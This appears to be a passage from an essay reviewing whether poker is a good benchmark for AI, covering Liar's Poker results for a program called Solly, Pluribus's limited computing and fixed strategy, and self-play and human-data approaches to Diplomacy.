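| Game | Opponent | Hands | Solly's result | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, three digits each | Elite humans | 100 | −4 | 10 |
| Two players, three digits each | OpenAI's o3 | 1,000 | +9 | 3 |
| Two players, three digits each | Program trained to exploit Solly | 1,000 | −12 | 3 |
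| Two players, five digits each | Elite humans | 100 | +10 | 10 |
| Three players, three digits each | Two elite humans | 100 | +17 | 15 |

The three-player result matters most here, but it is not statistically significant (p = 0.27), with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 13 units to a gain of 47. Solly would have needed about 310 hands for a lead of this size to reach two standard errors. The 100 hands played are too few to establish the paper's conclusion that Solly plays at an elite human level, though it may well be true.

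The researchers also trained programs to exploit two copies of Solly in the three-player game. These programs won about 25 units per 100 hands, more than Solly won from the humans, and a better exploiter might win even more. An opponent who had studied Solly for long enough could therefore probably beat it.

A preliminary test produced an effect that requires at least three players. Solly played against two copies of o3, which rarely considered bluffing, so their bids revealed their digits. The copy that acted right after the other copy and just before Solly won 15 units per 100 rounds, while the other copy lost 12 and Solly lost 3. The researchers call this a subtle form of collusion, although the copies had no agreement.

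Liar's Poker is therefore a more severe test of play against several opponents, but it does not test betting, because each opponent wins or loses one unit however confident the bidder is. The three-player experiment also used a much smaller game than the traditional one, in which each player has eight digits, each with ten possible values.

### Modest computing and a fixed strategy

Six-player poker may also be easier than it looked, since Pluribus used little computing power. It played on two processors, whereas AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics processors in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol.

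The hardware a program needs depends on its method as well as the game's difficulty. In 1997, Koller and Pfeffer wrote about solving full-scale poker that "it is unlikely that we will ever be able to do so" (quoted by Billings and colleagues). Eighteen years later, Cepheus had come extremely close to solving the heads-up limit game. Much of this progress came from better algorithms, and Pluribus continued it with its limited search. Poker still separates strong methods from weak ones, since language models continue to lose to near-equilibrium programs.

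Pluribus's fixed strategy is a more serious problem for the original case. Pluribus beat professionals without learning its opponents' habits, although Billings and colleagues had called opponent modeling "essential to success" and Korb and colleagues had considered it critical. At least one of the six abilities in the 1998 table was therefore unnecessary for beating professionals.

Brown and Sandholm had practical reasons for not making Pluribus adapt to its opponents. A program that departs from equilibrium to exploit an opponent becomes exploitable itself, because the opponent may change strategy at any moment. Known methods of adapting also need too many hands to compete with people outside small games. In a podcast by Imbue (2023), Brown said the poker work had aimed for a strategy that opponents could not beat even if they knew it. That aim is sensible against people who are good at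 finding weaknesses, but with six players there is no theoretical guarantee that Pluribus achieved it.

Whether poker tests opponent modeling depends largely on the opponents. In their review *Computer poker*, Rubin and Watson (2011) explain that a near-equilibrium strategy limits its losses but wins less from weak players than a strategy aimed at their mistakes. Professionals make few mistakes that a program could find within 10,000 deals. But in three-player Kuhn poker against a mixture of strong and weak programs, Ganzfried and colleagues' modeling program won more than the equilibrium strategies. Researchers who want to test opponent modeling can include weak opponents and rank programs by total winnings.

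### Known rules and no negotiation

Poker players know every legal action and exactly what each result is worth, whereas an attacker on a computer network may do something the defender never thought of. Poker also forbids players to cooperate, and one player's gain is always another's loss. Billings and colleagues listed business negotiation among the applications, but a business deal can benefit both sides.

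Rubin and Watson list clear rules, clear goals and a built-in score among the advantages of games for research. These features let researchers tell whether a change to a program has helped. But a good score is little evidence of how well the program would do where the rules are unclear or cooperation is useful.

Other games test some of what poker leaves out. In Stratego, each player tries to capture the opponent's flag, using pieces whose ranks the opponent can't see. Players have to remember and conceal information over a long game, but the game has only two players, so the equilibrium guarantee still applies.

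Diplomacy departs much further from two-player theory. Seven players compete for control of a map of Europe, all moving at the same time. In an example from Anthony and colleagues, France orders its unit in Paris to move to Burgundy, and Germany orders its unit in Munich there too. The units are equally strong, so neither gets in. France could break the tie by having its unit in Marseilles support the move, but Italy can cancel that support by attacking Marseilles. Germany therefore needs Italy's help to keep France out. Players normally negotiate before each turn, but much of the research uses the "no-press" version, in which they can communicate only through their moves.

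Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA entirely through self-play. Like CFR, it chooses actions by regret matching. It became superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy. In the seven-player game, a program trained on human games did extremely badly against six copies of DORA, but a single DORA underperformed against six such programs. It had apparently learned to play in a way that worked among its own copies but did not fit how people play.

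Bakhtin and colleagues point out that self-play without human data had been enough for six-player poker. Diplomacy exposed a weakness in self-play that six-player hold'em had not, which is evidence that hold'em is a mild test of whether a program's strategy fits the other players' strategies.

Human data has helped correct the weakness. In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) combined regret matching with a program trained on human games. The resulting program ranked in the top 2% of players on a Diplomacy website. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes earlier work that penalized a program for straying from human-like play. That program predicted human moves at least as well as pure imitation did, and played much better. Cicero, a 2022 program,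 reached human-level play in the version of Diplomacy with negotiation by combining a language model with strategic reasoning.

Diplomacy is less demanding than poker in other ways. Every player can see the whole board, and only the other players' intentions and next orders are hidden. A program could play it well without inferring private cards or deciding how much to bet.
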